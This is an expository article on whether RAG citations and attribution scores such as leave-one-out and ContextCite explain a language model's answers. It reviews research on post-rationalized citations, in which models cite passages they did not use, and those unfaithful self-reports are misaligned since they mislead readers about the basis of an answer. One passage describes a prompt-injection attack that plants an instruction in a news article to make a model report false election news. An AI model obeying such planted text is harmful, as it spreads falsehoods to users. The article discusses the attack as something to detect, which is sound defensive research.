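# Do source citations or SHAP-style scores explain a language model's answer?

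## How a retrieval-augmented answer gets its citations

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches short passages of text and places them in a language model's prompt with the question, and the model then writes an answer. Many RAG systems print citations beside the statements in their answers so that readers can check the sources. Whether a citation shows where a statement came from, as it appears to, depends on how the system attached it and on what one expects an explanation to do.

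Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. The search system supplies a passage containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model answers "Berlin [1]", where the number points to that passage. The passage supports the answer, but the model would have answered "Berlin" without it, since almost every language model learns that fact in training. The citation therefore may not explain why the model gave that answer.

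The example comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, who add a second passage about Berlin's night-life. A model that took its answer from the passage about the capital would produce the same answer and citation as a model that already had the answer and then found that passage to support it, although the second model is right for the wrong reason. A reader can catch the problem by looking only if the model cites the night-life passage, because the word "Berlin" happens to occur there. Wallat and colleagues call answering first and fitting a citation afterwards post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, write more bluntly that the citation goes "to whatever passage looks close enough".

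### From question to answer

A RAG system starts with a query, usually the user's question but sometimes a rewritten version of it. A retriever compares the query with a large collection of passages and returns a ranked list. The system pastes the top few passages into the prompt, along with the question and some instructions, and the model writes the answer.

The pipeline that Wallat and colleagues built for their experiments is fairly typical. They split Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and put the page title in front of each chunk. For every question, BM25, a long-established formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, selected 30 chunks. A slower neural model, ColBERT v2, reordered those 30, and the top five went into the prompt of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to produce grounded answers. The answer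 could therefore cite only those five chunks. If a better source was ranked sixth, readers could not tell from the answer that it had been left out.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe the generation step as a product of probabilities, one for each token of the answer. With $q$ for the question, $D$ for the retrieved passages and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the answer's tokens in order, the product is

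$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid q, D) = P(a_1 \mid q, D) \cdot P(a_2 \mid q, D, a_1) \cdots P(a_n \mid q, D, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

The model writes an answer one token at a time. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the question, the passages and the tokens already written, and the system picks one and appends it. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, determine how it computes these probabilities. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Passages and weights both affect every factor, and nothing in the product separates their contributions. The output is a string of tokens with no labels showing where they came from.

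A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without any passage. If the question is about the capital of Germany, the probability of "Berlin" is already close to one, so a passage can hardly raise it. For a sales figure in an unpublished company report, the probability of the right number is close to zero until the passage supplies it. Many cases lie between these, and the same sentence can come from the weights, the passage, or both. Trinh and colleagues give an example from software documentation, in which a passage correctly states that the function `df.append()` works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data. The model may have learned this in training and not need the passage, but a programmer who has to know which version the advice applies to does need it.

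In one experiment, a model usually followed the passages it was given even when it could have supplied their content itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took questions that a model had answered with the help of passages, replaced a value such as a date throughout those passages with a false one, and asked again. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims. It followed the altered passages for 191 of those 220.

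Even if the model "would have said Berlin anyway", the passage may have influenced its answer. The model still answers "Berlin" without the passage, but it may well answer "Bonn" if the passage is altered to read "Bonn", though a fact as entrenched as the capital of Germany could resist the edit better than the values in that experiment did.

### Three ways to attach a citation

The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) sorts systems by when they get their evidence. Of the approaches that use sources outside the model's weights, 58 percent retrieve before the model writes and 18 percent search after it has written the answer. Another 20 percent use evidence supplied with the task, as in summarization, and the remaining 4 percent let the model request evidence while it writes. The timing of the citation matters more here, and these figures don't cover it, because a system can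 retrieve sources before writing and still add the citations afterward.

The simplest method is to have the model answer first, then use a search engine to find text that agrees with the answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses a version of this as a baseline, in which Gemma writes an answer, a program splits the answer and the documents into sentences, and two similarity measures (BM25 and a small neural model) find the matching evidence. In the plain form of the method, the cited passage was not in the prompt, so it cannot have influenced the answer, and the citation doesn't explain how the answer arose. The citation can still be useful because it shows that someone has written down what the model asserts, and a search that finds nothing is a useful warning.

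Other systems run a separate attribution step over passages that were in the prompt. *MEGAMEM* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for company records, tested on a benchmark of 500 questions over more than 500,000 documents. MegaMem puts evidence from at most five documents into the prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answers from that evidence alone. A second call to the same model then receives the final answer and the same evidence, and returns the identifiers of the documents that directly support a claim in the answer.

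When Song and colleagues removed this step, the average number of reported documents rose from 2.31 to 5.00, the system's maximum, but no measure of answer quality changed. Quality could not have changed, because the step runs after the answer is final. Even removing the whole citation process would leave the answers the same, which illustrates how loosely the citations are connected to them.

The instructions for the second call forbid citing evidence that is related to the topic "but unused". However, the call receives only the answer and the evidence, with no trace of the computation that produced the answer, so "unused" can only mean "does not support the answer". The second call shortened the list of sources but barely improved it. On the 400 questions that Song and colleagues held out from development, the share of reported documents that the evaluation counted as invalid fell from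 0.774 to 0.760. This suggests that the step removed good sources nearly as readily as bad ones, though most of the results come from single runs and a difference this small may be noise. Unlike a citation found by searching after the fact, a MegaMem citation also shows that the passage was in the prompt and so could have influenced the answer.

Some after-the-fact methods examine the model's computation. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace sources through a model's hidden states (the intermediate numbers it computes for each token) or its attention patterns (how heavily each position draws on earlier ones). Another option is to remove passages and measure how the output changes. Wallat and colleagues call after-the-fact citations unfaithful by design, meaning that they do not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. This seems right for methods that match one text against another,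 though they will sometimes name the true source by luck. It would be too sweeping for methods that examine the computation, which should be judged by how well they measure a source's influence on the answer.

The remaining method is inline citation, where the model writes the citation markers as part of the answer. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied it in a very small setting. They gave the model one passage, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked it for the capital of Uganda. They told it to cite the passage if it was relevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if it was not, and never to cite information that did not come from the document. Once the model has written "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", whether it cites the passage depends on whether the next token is an opening bracket or a full stop.

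In the formula above, the probability of the bracket depends on the passage, the question and the words already written, and those words are the same whether "Kampala" came from the passage or from the weights. The model's internal state might carry some trace of the difference, but the choice of bracket need not depend on it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only model van Dort and Heuss examined, the choice relied heavily on matching the name in the question to the same name in the passage. They infer that citing may run in parallel to answering, but they did not map how the model produces the answer itself.

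An inline citation is a kind of self-report, and Wallat and colleagues group it with other explanations that models generate about their own outputs. It may reveal more about how the model produced the answer than a citation added by text matching, because the model generates the answer and the citation in the same run. But the model doesn't always choose its citations while writing the answer. Cohere's prompt template for Command R+ has the model predict which passages are relevant, predict which ones it should cite, write an answer without citations, and then write the answer again with citations.

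*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing during generation with citing afterwards on four datasets. On ALCE, a question-answering benchmark, the advanced method for citing afterwards recovered 75 percent of the reference citations, while its inline counterpart recovered 37 percent. On FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, inline citing scored higher on correctness (94 percent against 75) but recovered only 27 percent of the reference citations, against 74 percent for citing afterwards. The paper recommends citing afterwards as the first choice for high-stakes uses, which is reasonable if the purpose is to let people check claims. But its measures compare citations with reference lists and source texts, so a method could score highest even if none of its citations played any part in producing an answer.

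### Justification and explanation

A justification gives a reader grounds for believing a statement, while an explanation of a model's answer gives the reasons the model produced it. People often treat the two as the same, usually without harm. For example, a doctor who prescribes from memory may cite a textbook she has not opened in years, and the reference is still a good justification. Likewise, the Berlin passage justifies the answer "Berlin" however the model produced it.

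*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution pairs a statement with a source that supports it. The test for support might be a word-for-word match, a valid paraphrase, or entailment, which means that the statement follows from the source. The test doesn't involve the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model produced it. A contributive attribution rates how important a source was to a particular model's output by comparing that output with what the model would have produced without the source.

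Worledge and colleagues use the example of a question about the diameter of the moon, which a model answers with "3,475 kilometers". If leaving out a source changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source contributed. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because the content is the same. They define contribution for training documents by comparing the model with one trained without the document. In an appendix, they extend the definition to text in the prompt by asking what the model would have output without that text. This version applies to retrieved passages. Under it, the Berlin passage corroborates the answer but contributes nothing to its content, although altering the passage, as Abbas and colleagues did, might give a different result. Worledge and colleagues write that citation methods in general "are not designed to explain model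 behavior".

Research on explaining AI systems similarly distinguishes faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation reflects the process behind the model's output, from plausibility, the extent to which it convinces a reader. A post-rationalized citation can be as plausible as any other, because its passage agrees with the answer, which is what a careful reader would check. Abbas and colleagues describe a citation as carrying two claims, that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it, and reading the passage can confirm only the first.

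The word "faithfulness" is often confusing. Much of the work on evaluating RAG systems uses "answer faithfulness" to mean that the source text supports the answer, which is more clearly called groundedness. If the passage supports the answer "Berlin", that answer is fully grounded even when it came entirely from the model's weights, so a perfect score for this kind of faithfulness doesn't show how the model produced the answer. Wallat and colleagues introduce the term "citation faithfulness" to mean that the passage both supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it.

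Whether the Berlin citation explains the answer depends on which of four accounts of explanation one uses. On the support account, it does, because the passage backs the answer, which a reader can confirm. On the causal account, the passage must also have helped produce the answer, which the citation alone cannot establish. On the shared-credit account, an explanation must give how much each passage contributed, using a number such as the Shapley value. SHAP methods estimate this value, which is a passage's average effect on the output over all the orders in which the passages could be added. On the most demanding account, an explanation must describe the model's own reasoning, the steps that led from the question and the passages to the word "Berlin".

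## The view that supporting evidence is explanation enough

A reader who asks why a model gave an answer often wants to know why she should believe it. A passage that supports the answer may be all the explanation she needs. If she doubts the answer "Berlin", she can resolve her doubt by reading the cited passage. A full record of the model's computation would give her little more reason to believe the answer.

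Scholars treat footnotes the same way. Nobody faults a historian who learned the date of a treaty at school for citing a printed edition of it. A note that read "I remember this from school" would more accurately describe how the historian came to believe the date, but it wouldn't help a reader who doubts it.

People can also check support using only the sentence and the passage. This works for a commercial model with secret weights, and two people who disagree about the result can argue over the same text. Finding out what caused an answer requires rerunning the model on altered prompts or examining its internal computation, and few readers can do either.

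### The "according to" test

Much of the later work on citations builds on a definition of support that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues gave in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). They call a sentence s attributable to identified sources (AIS) if an ordinary reader would agree to the statement "According to P, s", where P is the source the system supplied. In the paper's example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The reply doesn't name Harrison or the album, so a rater has to add both names before testing it. It counts as attributable to a Wikipedia paragraph that dates his birth to February 1943 and the album's release to November 1968, although the reader must do the subtraction.

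In the studies by Rashkin and colleagues, five raters judged each output. The raters first saw the output without its source and decided whether they could understand it. They then read the source and judged whether everything in the output followed from it. Rashkin and colleagues did not ask them to judge whether the source was right, which they think should be measured separately, so a false sentence can pass the test if its source contains the same error.

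In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model, GopherCite, to supply such evidence itself. GopherCite is a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher that writes an answer and then quotes, word for word, a page that Google Search returned. Readers can check a quotation faster than a whole web page. The researchers rewarded the model during training for answers that people preferred. Human raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them of it. GopherCite met both standards on 80 percent of a set of factual questions and on 67 percent of a set of questions that ask for longer explanations. When it declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90 and 80 percent.

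Menick and colleagues allow that one could view such an answer as a kind of explanation, but they add that their method makes no attempt to guarantee that the evidence describes why the model made the claim. GopherCite writes in a fixed order. With $q$ for the question and $D$ for the retrieved documents,

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{quotation} \mid q, D) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, D) \cdot P(\text{quotation} \mid \text{answer}, q, D).$$

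The documents are in the prompt from the start and may well shape the answer, but the model picks the quotation after the answer is complete.

In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) compared systems on a task that requires both an answer and a passage supporting it. They argue that this spares evaluators from deciding what is true, which is hard for all but the simplest claims, and lets users judge how far to trust the source. Because human rating is expensive, they also tried an automatic judge, a language model trained to recognize entailment. Its scores for whole systems correlated closely with human scores (0.96), but it agreed with people much less well on individual questions. Developers can therefore use such a judge to rank systems, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular citation supports its answer.

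### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, which extended the automatic method to answers of several sentences, each with its own citations. The scores depend on an entailment model. Let $\varphi(P, s) = 1$ if that model classifies the text $P$ as entailing the sentence $s$, and $0$ otherwise.

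Citation recall measures whether the citations on a sentence, taken together, support all of it. A sentence $s$ that cites the set of passages $C$ has a recall of 1 if $C$ contains at least one passage and $\varphi(C, s) = 1$, and 0 otherwise. The recall of the answer is the average over its sentences.

Citation precision penalizes citations that a sentence could do without. A cited passage $c$ counts as irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it:

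$$\varphi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1.$$

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations. If two cited passages each support the whole sentence, both citations score 1. Gao and colleagues chose this rule because human writers often cite more than one source for an important claim.

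Suppose a model writes three sentences about Berlin and attaches four citations, to passages A to D.

| Sentence | Cited passage | Content of the passage | Recall of the sentence | Precision of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | A | Berlin is Germany's capital | 1 | 1 |
| It became the capital of reunified Germany in 1990, and parliament moved there in 1999. | B | Berlin became the capital in 1990 | 1 | 0 |
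| (same sentence) | C | Berlin became the capital in 1990; parliament moved in 1999 | (same) | 1 |
| It has more than three million inhabitants. | D | Berlin's night-life | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 2/3. Two of the four citations score 1, so precision is 1/2. Passage D scores 0 because its sentence has no support. Passage B scores 0 because it covers only half of its sentence, while passage C covers all of it.

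The score for B seems harsh, since B is accurate and relevant. If C mentioned only the 1999 move, the sentence would need both passages, so both would score 1 and precision would rise to 3/4, even though B had not changed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalizes partial support. Their automatic scores agreed with human judgments 85.1 percent of the time on recall and 77.6 percent on precision. People accepted about a third of the citations that the rule had marked as irrelevant.

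Researchers still use these measures. In 2026, Yu and colleagues evaluated C²-Cite on ALCE's three datasets with the same entailment model that Gao and colleagues used.

### What CiteEval changes

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that testing only whether the cited passages entail the answer is too narrow. Suppose a model explains inertia and cites a science-fiction film script that states the principle correctly, but doesn't cite a physics book that was also retrieved. Citation recall is perfect, though most readers would prefer the physics book. CiteEval therefore judges citations against everything the system retrieved.

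It also exempts sentences that no retrieved passage could be expected to support. Raters first sort each sentence into one of four classes, then rate citations only for sentences in the retrieval class. The shares below come from 1,200 answers written by four models.

| Class | What belongs in it | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Sentences that repeat or rephrase the question | "You're asking about Newton's first law" | 0.6% |
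| Retrieval | Sentences that the passages support fully or in part | A fact that a passage states | 87.0% |
| Response | Sentences that follow from earlier sentences of the answer | The calories in an Oreo without its filling, by subtraction | 9.3% |
| Model | Sentences that only the model's own knowledge can account for | The formula of phenol, when the passages give only its molar mass | 3.1% |

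For each retrieval sentence, raters then edit the citations. They can delete a citation that is misleading, substandard or redundant, or they can add one that supplies missing evidence, a better source or extra credibility. Finally, they rate the original citations from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating 62.0 percent of the time and the lowest rating 10.3 percent of the time.

An automatic version of CiteEval that uses GPT-4o correlated at 0.731 with human ratings of individual sentences, compared with 0.409 for ALCE's recall. The comparison somewhat favors CiteEval because the human raters followed CiteEval's guidelines. Another recall measure that also uses GPT-4o as its judge reached 0.607, so the stronger judge may account for much of the improvement.

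Raters assign the four classes by what each sentence says, not by where the model got it. Under the guidelines, the model class is only for statements that nobody could find in, or infer from, the question, the passages or the rest of the answer. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" therefore goes into the retrieval class whenever a passage states it, even if the model would have written the sentence anyway. Because the 3.1 percent covers only sentences without a basis in the passages or the rest of the prompt and answer, the share that models wrote from memory could be far larger.

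### How often citations support their claims

Published rates vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. Rates are high when a test checks only whether cited claims are supported by the pages they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives results from one such test, FACT, that range from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches repeatedly and writes long reports, to 94 percent for Claude with search. Deep Research came out in February 2025, so the lower figure may be out of date.

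Support rates fall when the count includes claims without a citation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked all the claims in agents' answers and found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30 to 46 percent of cases. Many other claims had support in search results that the agent had retrieved but never cited, so the reader has no pointer to that evidence.

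The same study gives some evidence that support is worth having. In ChatGPT's answers, claims supported by their own citations had the highest factuality score, 3.47, and claims supported only by uncited results scored 3.33. Claims that none of the pages supported were less factual than the rest.

*CiteEval* shows how much a system's score can depend on which sentences are counted. LongCite-9B, a model tuned to produce citations, scored 0.843 when the automatic judge considered only sentences with citations, and 0.564 when it considered every sentence that needed one. GPT-4o's scores differed much less, at 0.949 and 0.898.

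The rate also depends on how strict the judge is. *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for scientific research agents, uses a language model to check citations. If an answer includes only a reference's title, with no quotation, the judge is instructed to count the reference as supporting when the title suggests that the paper is relevant, so a citation can pass without the judge seeing any of the paper's text. By contrast, *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public search and research tools in August 2025, found that models often cited an irrelevant source even when a supporting one existed.

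### Support without influence

Anyone who thinks supporting evidence is explanation enough must accept that a citation can get a perfect score even if its passage played no part in producing the answer, because the scoring function $\varphi$ takes only a passage and a sentence as input.

In Bohnet and colleagues' comparison of systems, PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, answered questions without any retrieved text, and a search then looked for a passage that contained each answer. Raters judged 55.6 percent of these answers attributable to the passage, although the passages could not have influenced the answers. The figure for the best system that retrieved before answering was 65.5 percent.

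*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a similar result on ALCE, where one model added citations to another model's answers about as well as the model that wrote them. Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with citations. The researchers then removed the citations and had a much smaller model, Granite 3.2 8B with an add-on trained for citing, add new ones. The original citations scored 59.7 on F1, which combines recall and precision, and the new ones scored 59.8.

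Citations added after an answer is written don't always score so well. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory and then matched passages to its sentences. Citation recall on one dataset was 26.7 percent, compared with 73.6 percent when the model had the passages in its prompt. The answers from memory were almost as accurate, but they often resembled none of the retrieved passages. Low recall may therefore hint that an answer did not come from the passages, but a reader cannot conclude from high recall that it did.

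Defenders of the support account can accept all of this and reply that it doesn't matter whether the model got Harrison's age from the passage or from its training, because the passage gives two dates and the reader can subtract one from the other. The reply seems right for a fact that a reader can check in a minute.

This view is less convincing when the reader can't check the evidence. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug is safe for patients with kidney disease, and a model writes two pages that draw on forty studies. She will look up a few of the citations and take the rest on trust. A high measured rate of correct citations can justify this trust for individual sentences, much as people trust the unchecked footnotes of a careful scholar, but only if the rate was measured on comparable material. The standard tests are a poor guide here. Rashkin and colleagues told raters to flag any source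 that was hard to understand without expert knowledge, and left flagged items out of the scores. Gao and colleagues note that ALCE doesn't cover questions that require several steps of reasoning.

Even a perfect score for citation support would not show what an answer leaves out. If the system retrieved twelve trials, nine of which found harm, and the model describes only the other three, every sentence can have full recall and precision while the answer misleads the doctor. *DeepTRACE* found that between 54.7 and 94.8 percent of answers from deep-research tools were one-sided, depending on the tool. Some of that may reflect one-sided sources, but the score would not distinguish a fair summary from a selective one.

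The conclusion of a synthesis is a further problem. "On balance, the drug is safe at a reduced dose" may follow from no single study. If it rests only on the sentences before it, *CiteEval* puts it in the response class and gives it no citation rating, even though the doctor will act on it. The missing rating does little harm when the inference is short. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a film trilogy's total running time, which a reader can confirm by adding three numbers. But the doctor would have to redo much of the review to confirm a judgment about forty studies. A lawyer who asks how courts in a dozen states treat a contract clause has the same problem, because each case may support the sentence that cites it while the overall reading of the law is wrong.

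In systems with several agents, one agent may search and write notes while another writes the report from them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses the label "uncited input reliance" for a sentence in the report that the notes support, but where some of the lines it depends on have no citation. A reader who tries to trace such a sentence to its source can get only as far as a note that another model wrote.

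The footnote analogy also fails for work of this kind. Medical journals expect a systematic review to include how studies were searched for, which ones were excluded and why, because readers can't repeat the work themselves. A defender could extend the support account by giving readers every retrieved passage and asking whether the answer as a whole represents them fairly. Readers could check this without looking inside the model, and they would catch many omissions. But the check would not show whether the model had weighed the studies or had started from a conclusion and picked passages to fit. The doctor can't verify the judgment herself, so she has reason to care which happened.

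## The view that a citation explains only if the passage caused the answer

On the causal account, a citation explains a statement only if the cited passage helped to produce it. The doctor wants to know which of the forty studies shaped the model's conclusion, and she can't learn that from a list of studies that agree with it.

Wallat and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of citation faithfulness. A citation of passage $a$ for statement $s$ is faithful if $a$ was among the retrieved passages, $a$ supports $s$, and $a$ causally affected $s$. This definition includes the support account's test, so every faithful citation is also correct. If a model misreads a passage about Bonn and writes something false, the passage caused the statement but doesn't support it, so the citation isn't faithful.

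Because this definition is abstract, Wallat and colleagues give two conditions that every faithful citation must meet. If the relevant content of the cited passage changes, the model should either make a different statement or reach the same one from another source, such as another passage or its own memory. Adding irrelevant passages should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

The condition about altered content is hard to test from the model's output alone. Suppose an experimenter changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage and the model still answers "Berlin". The model may never have used the passage, or it may have used the original version and answered from memory only after the edit. Wallat and colleagues therefore tested the condition about irrelevant passages, by adding words from the model's answers to such passages. The model often cited them.

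They had reason to expect this, because inline citations are self-reports, like the reasoning steps a model writes out when asked to. Earlier research had found that models rely heavily on such steps in some tasks but only add them to a finished answer in others. Wallat and colleagues propose that a faithful model should cite itself or omit the citation when it answers from its weights.

### Having a reason and using it

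Philosophers have a similar problem with beliefs. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students, Anna and Barry, whose exceptional results in papers and exams give them strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes it because of this evidence, but Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Anna's belief seems better than Barry's, although her evidence is no better than his.

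The basing relation is the connection between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. According to the causal theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes it in an appropriate way. By analogy, if a model has a supporting passage in its prompt but answers from its weights, its answer isn't based on that passage.

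The difference doesn't matter to someone who has seen the marks, since Barry's prediction is as likely to come true as Anna's. But if the marks had been poor, Anna would have changed her mind and Barry would not, so someone who hears only their conclusions should trust Anna more. The doctor is in that position for most of the forty studies.

Comparing training to hope about an exam result is somewhat unfair to models, because training is often a good guide to facts. An answer from the weights is usually fine for the capital of Germany, but it is more worrying for the safe dose of a drug, because regulators may have revised the dose after the model's training ended.

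### What causal information adds

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) set out in *ContextCite* to find the parts of a prompt that led a model to make a given statement, a task they call context attribution. They point out that it can help with errors that a search for supporting text would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that search may find nothing, but a causal method should return the misread sentence, and a person can then see what went wrong.

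In one experiment, the researchers used their attribution method, ContextCite, to predict errors. Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, and ContextCite picked out the sentences that had most influenced each answer. The researchers then gave the model only those sentences and asked whether its answer was correct. The model's probability of answering "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones better than when it had the whole context. Some of this gain may come from the shorter prompt, since the model also answered questions better with only the most influential sentences.

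Causal information can also expose a poisoned source. An attacker might plant an instruction in a news article that makes any model that reads it report that a candidate has dropped out of an election. Checking whether the article supports the answer does little to reveal the attack, because the planted text may agree with the answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time, across handwritten and program-optimized attacks. An attacker who spread the false claim over several articles might be harder to catch.

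If a company's assistant keeps quoting an old price, staff need to know which page to correct. Correcting the cited page won't help if the price came from another page or from the model's weights.

### Removing one passage at a time

The most direct way to measure a passage's influence is to remove it and see how much less likely the original answer becomes. With $R$ for that answer, $q$ for the question and $D$ for the retrieved passages, the leave-one-out score of passage $d_i$ is

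$$\text{LOO}_i = \log P(R \mid q, D) - \log P(R \mid q, D \setminus \{d_i\}).$$

A program feeds the model the shortened prompt and the original answer, rather than having it write a new one, and records the probability of each token. Suppose a sales figure has a probability of 0.8 with all the passages and 0.1 without the company report. The report's score is $\log(0.8/0.1)$, or about 2.08. If removing the passage about Germany's capital lowers the probability of "Berlin" from 0.99 to 0.98, that passage scores about 0.01.

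A drawback of scoring a fixed string of words is that it can credit a source that changed only how the answer was expressed. In Worledge and colleagues' example about the moon, a source that changed only the answer's units did not count as contributing. Leave-one-out would probably give that source a positive score, because the original wording becomes less likely without it.

Duplicate passages cause a more serious problem. If two reports both give the sales figure, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both score close to zero. The scores suggest that neither report mattered, although removing both would ruin the answer.

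The method is also slow, because it needs one run of the model for each source (a passage or sentence, say) and one more for the full prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts:

- **Reusing computation.** The model's calculations for the text before a removed source don't change, so a program can store them. This made scoring about 1.6 times as fast, with almost no change in the scores.
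- **Working from paragraphs to sentences.** The program scores whole paragraphs, discards those with low scores and scores sentences only in the rest. On one dataset, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family scores the large model's answer. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the scores correlated at 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and at 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model.

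Together, these shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times as fast, and it then takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the answer. However, a smaller model's scores are evidence about the large model only to the extent that the two behave alike. The smaller model will often know less, so it may need a passage that the large model could have done without. A high average correlation could hide such cases.

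### How ContextCite works

ContextCite removes many sentences at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered. It has four steps:

1. Split the context into $d$ sentences and draw random masks. A mask $v$ is a list of ones and zeros that determines which sentences stay, and each sentence has an even chance of staying.
2. For each mask, delete the other sentences and compute $f(v)$, the probability that the model assigns to the original answer.
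3. Convert each probability $p$ to a logit, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but logits can take any value, which suits them better to a linear fit.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from the mask. The weight of each sentence in this formula is its attribution score.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights. With $g(v)$ for the logit, $w_j$ for the weight of sentence $j$ and $b$ for a constant, it minimizes

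$$\sum_i \big(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose this method because they found that only a few sentences usually matter to a statement. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 masks were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the answer.

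To attribute one statement within a longer answer, the program scores only that statement's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place. This could understate a passage's influence, because if the model has already written the sales figure in its opening sentence, it can copy the figure from there even after the company report has been removed.

Suppose that only two sentences matter to the answer "40 million euros". Sentence A gives the number and sentence B gives the currency.

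| Sentences kept | Probability of the answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| A only | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B only | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| Neither | 0.012 | −4.39 |

A weight of 4.39 for A, a weight of 2.20 for B and a constant of −4.39 reproduce all four logits. Suppose instead that A and B each contain the complete answer, so that its probability stays at 0.90 unless both are missing. Leave-one-out would give each sentence a score of zero. ContextCite detects their effect because some of its masks remove both, and the best linear fit, ignoring the penalty, gives each a weight of 3.30. But no linear formula can express "either one is enough", and this one predicts a probability of 0.06 when both are missing, five times the true value.

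### Two tests of attribution scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests to compare attribution methods. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures how much less likely the answer becomes when a program removes the $k$ sentences with the highest scores:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = \log P(R \mid q, D) - \log P(R \mid q, D \setminus \text{top } k).$$

In the table's example, a method that ranks A first gets a top-1 drop of $\log(0.90/0.10)$, or 2.20, while one that ranks B first gets 0.59.

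The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores at once. For each of several random masks, a program adds up the scores of the sentences that stay, and this sum serves as a prediction. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the predictions and the actual probabilities:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\}, \{w \cdot v_1, \dots, w \cdot v_m\}\big).$$

A score of 1 means the predictions put the masks in the right order. In the example, ContextCite's weights score 1 over the four masks when A and B supply different parts of the answer, and 0.82 when A and B are duplicates.

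On two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out. Adding up the model's attention to each sentence worked nearly as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for the smaller Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out is optimal by construction when only one sentence is removed ($k = 1$), so ContextCite can beat it only when several are removed. Duplicates are probably one reason it does.

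Both tests measure how well scores predict what happens when text is removed. They can show which method predicts this best, but not whether removal is the right way to define influence.

### When there are more sentences than measurements

In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations in which AI agents carried out tasks for users. In one dataset, the median conversation had 77 sentences, and they used 64 masks. With only 64 measurements, infinitely many sets of 77 weights fit equally well. The penalty selects among them by favoring sets with few non-zero weights.

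The Antarctica example had even fewer masks per sentence, so a low number isn't always a problem. Few masks are enough if only a few sentences matter. But a conclusion drawn from forty studies may depend a little on each of them, and the penalty could then give a score of zero to a sentence that had a small effect.

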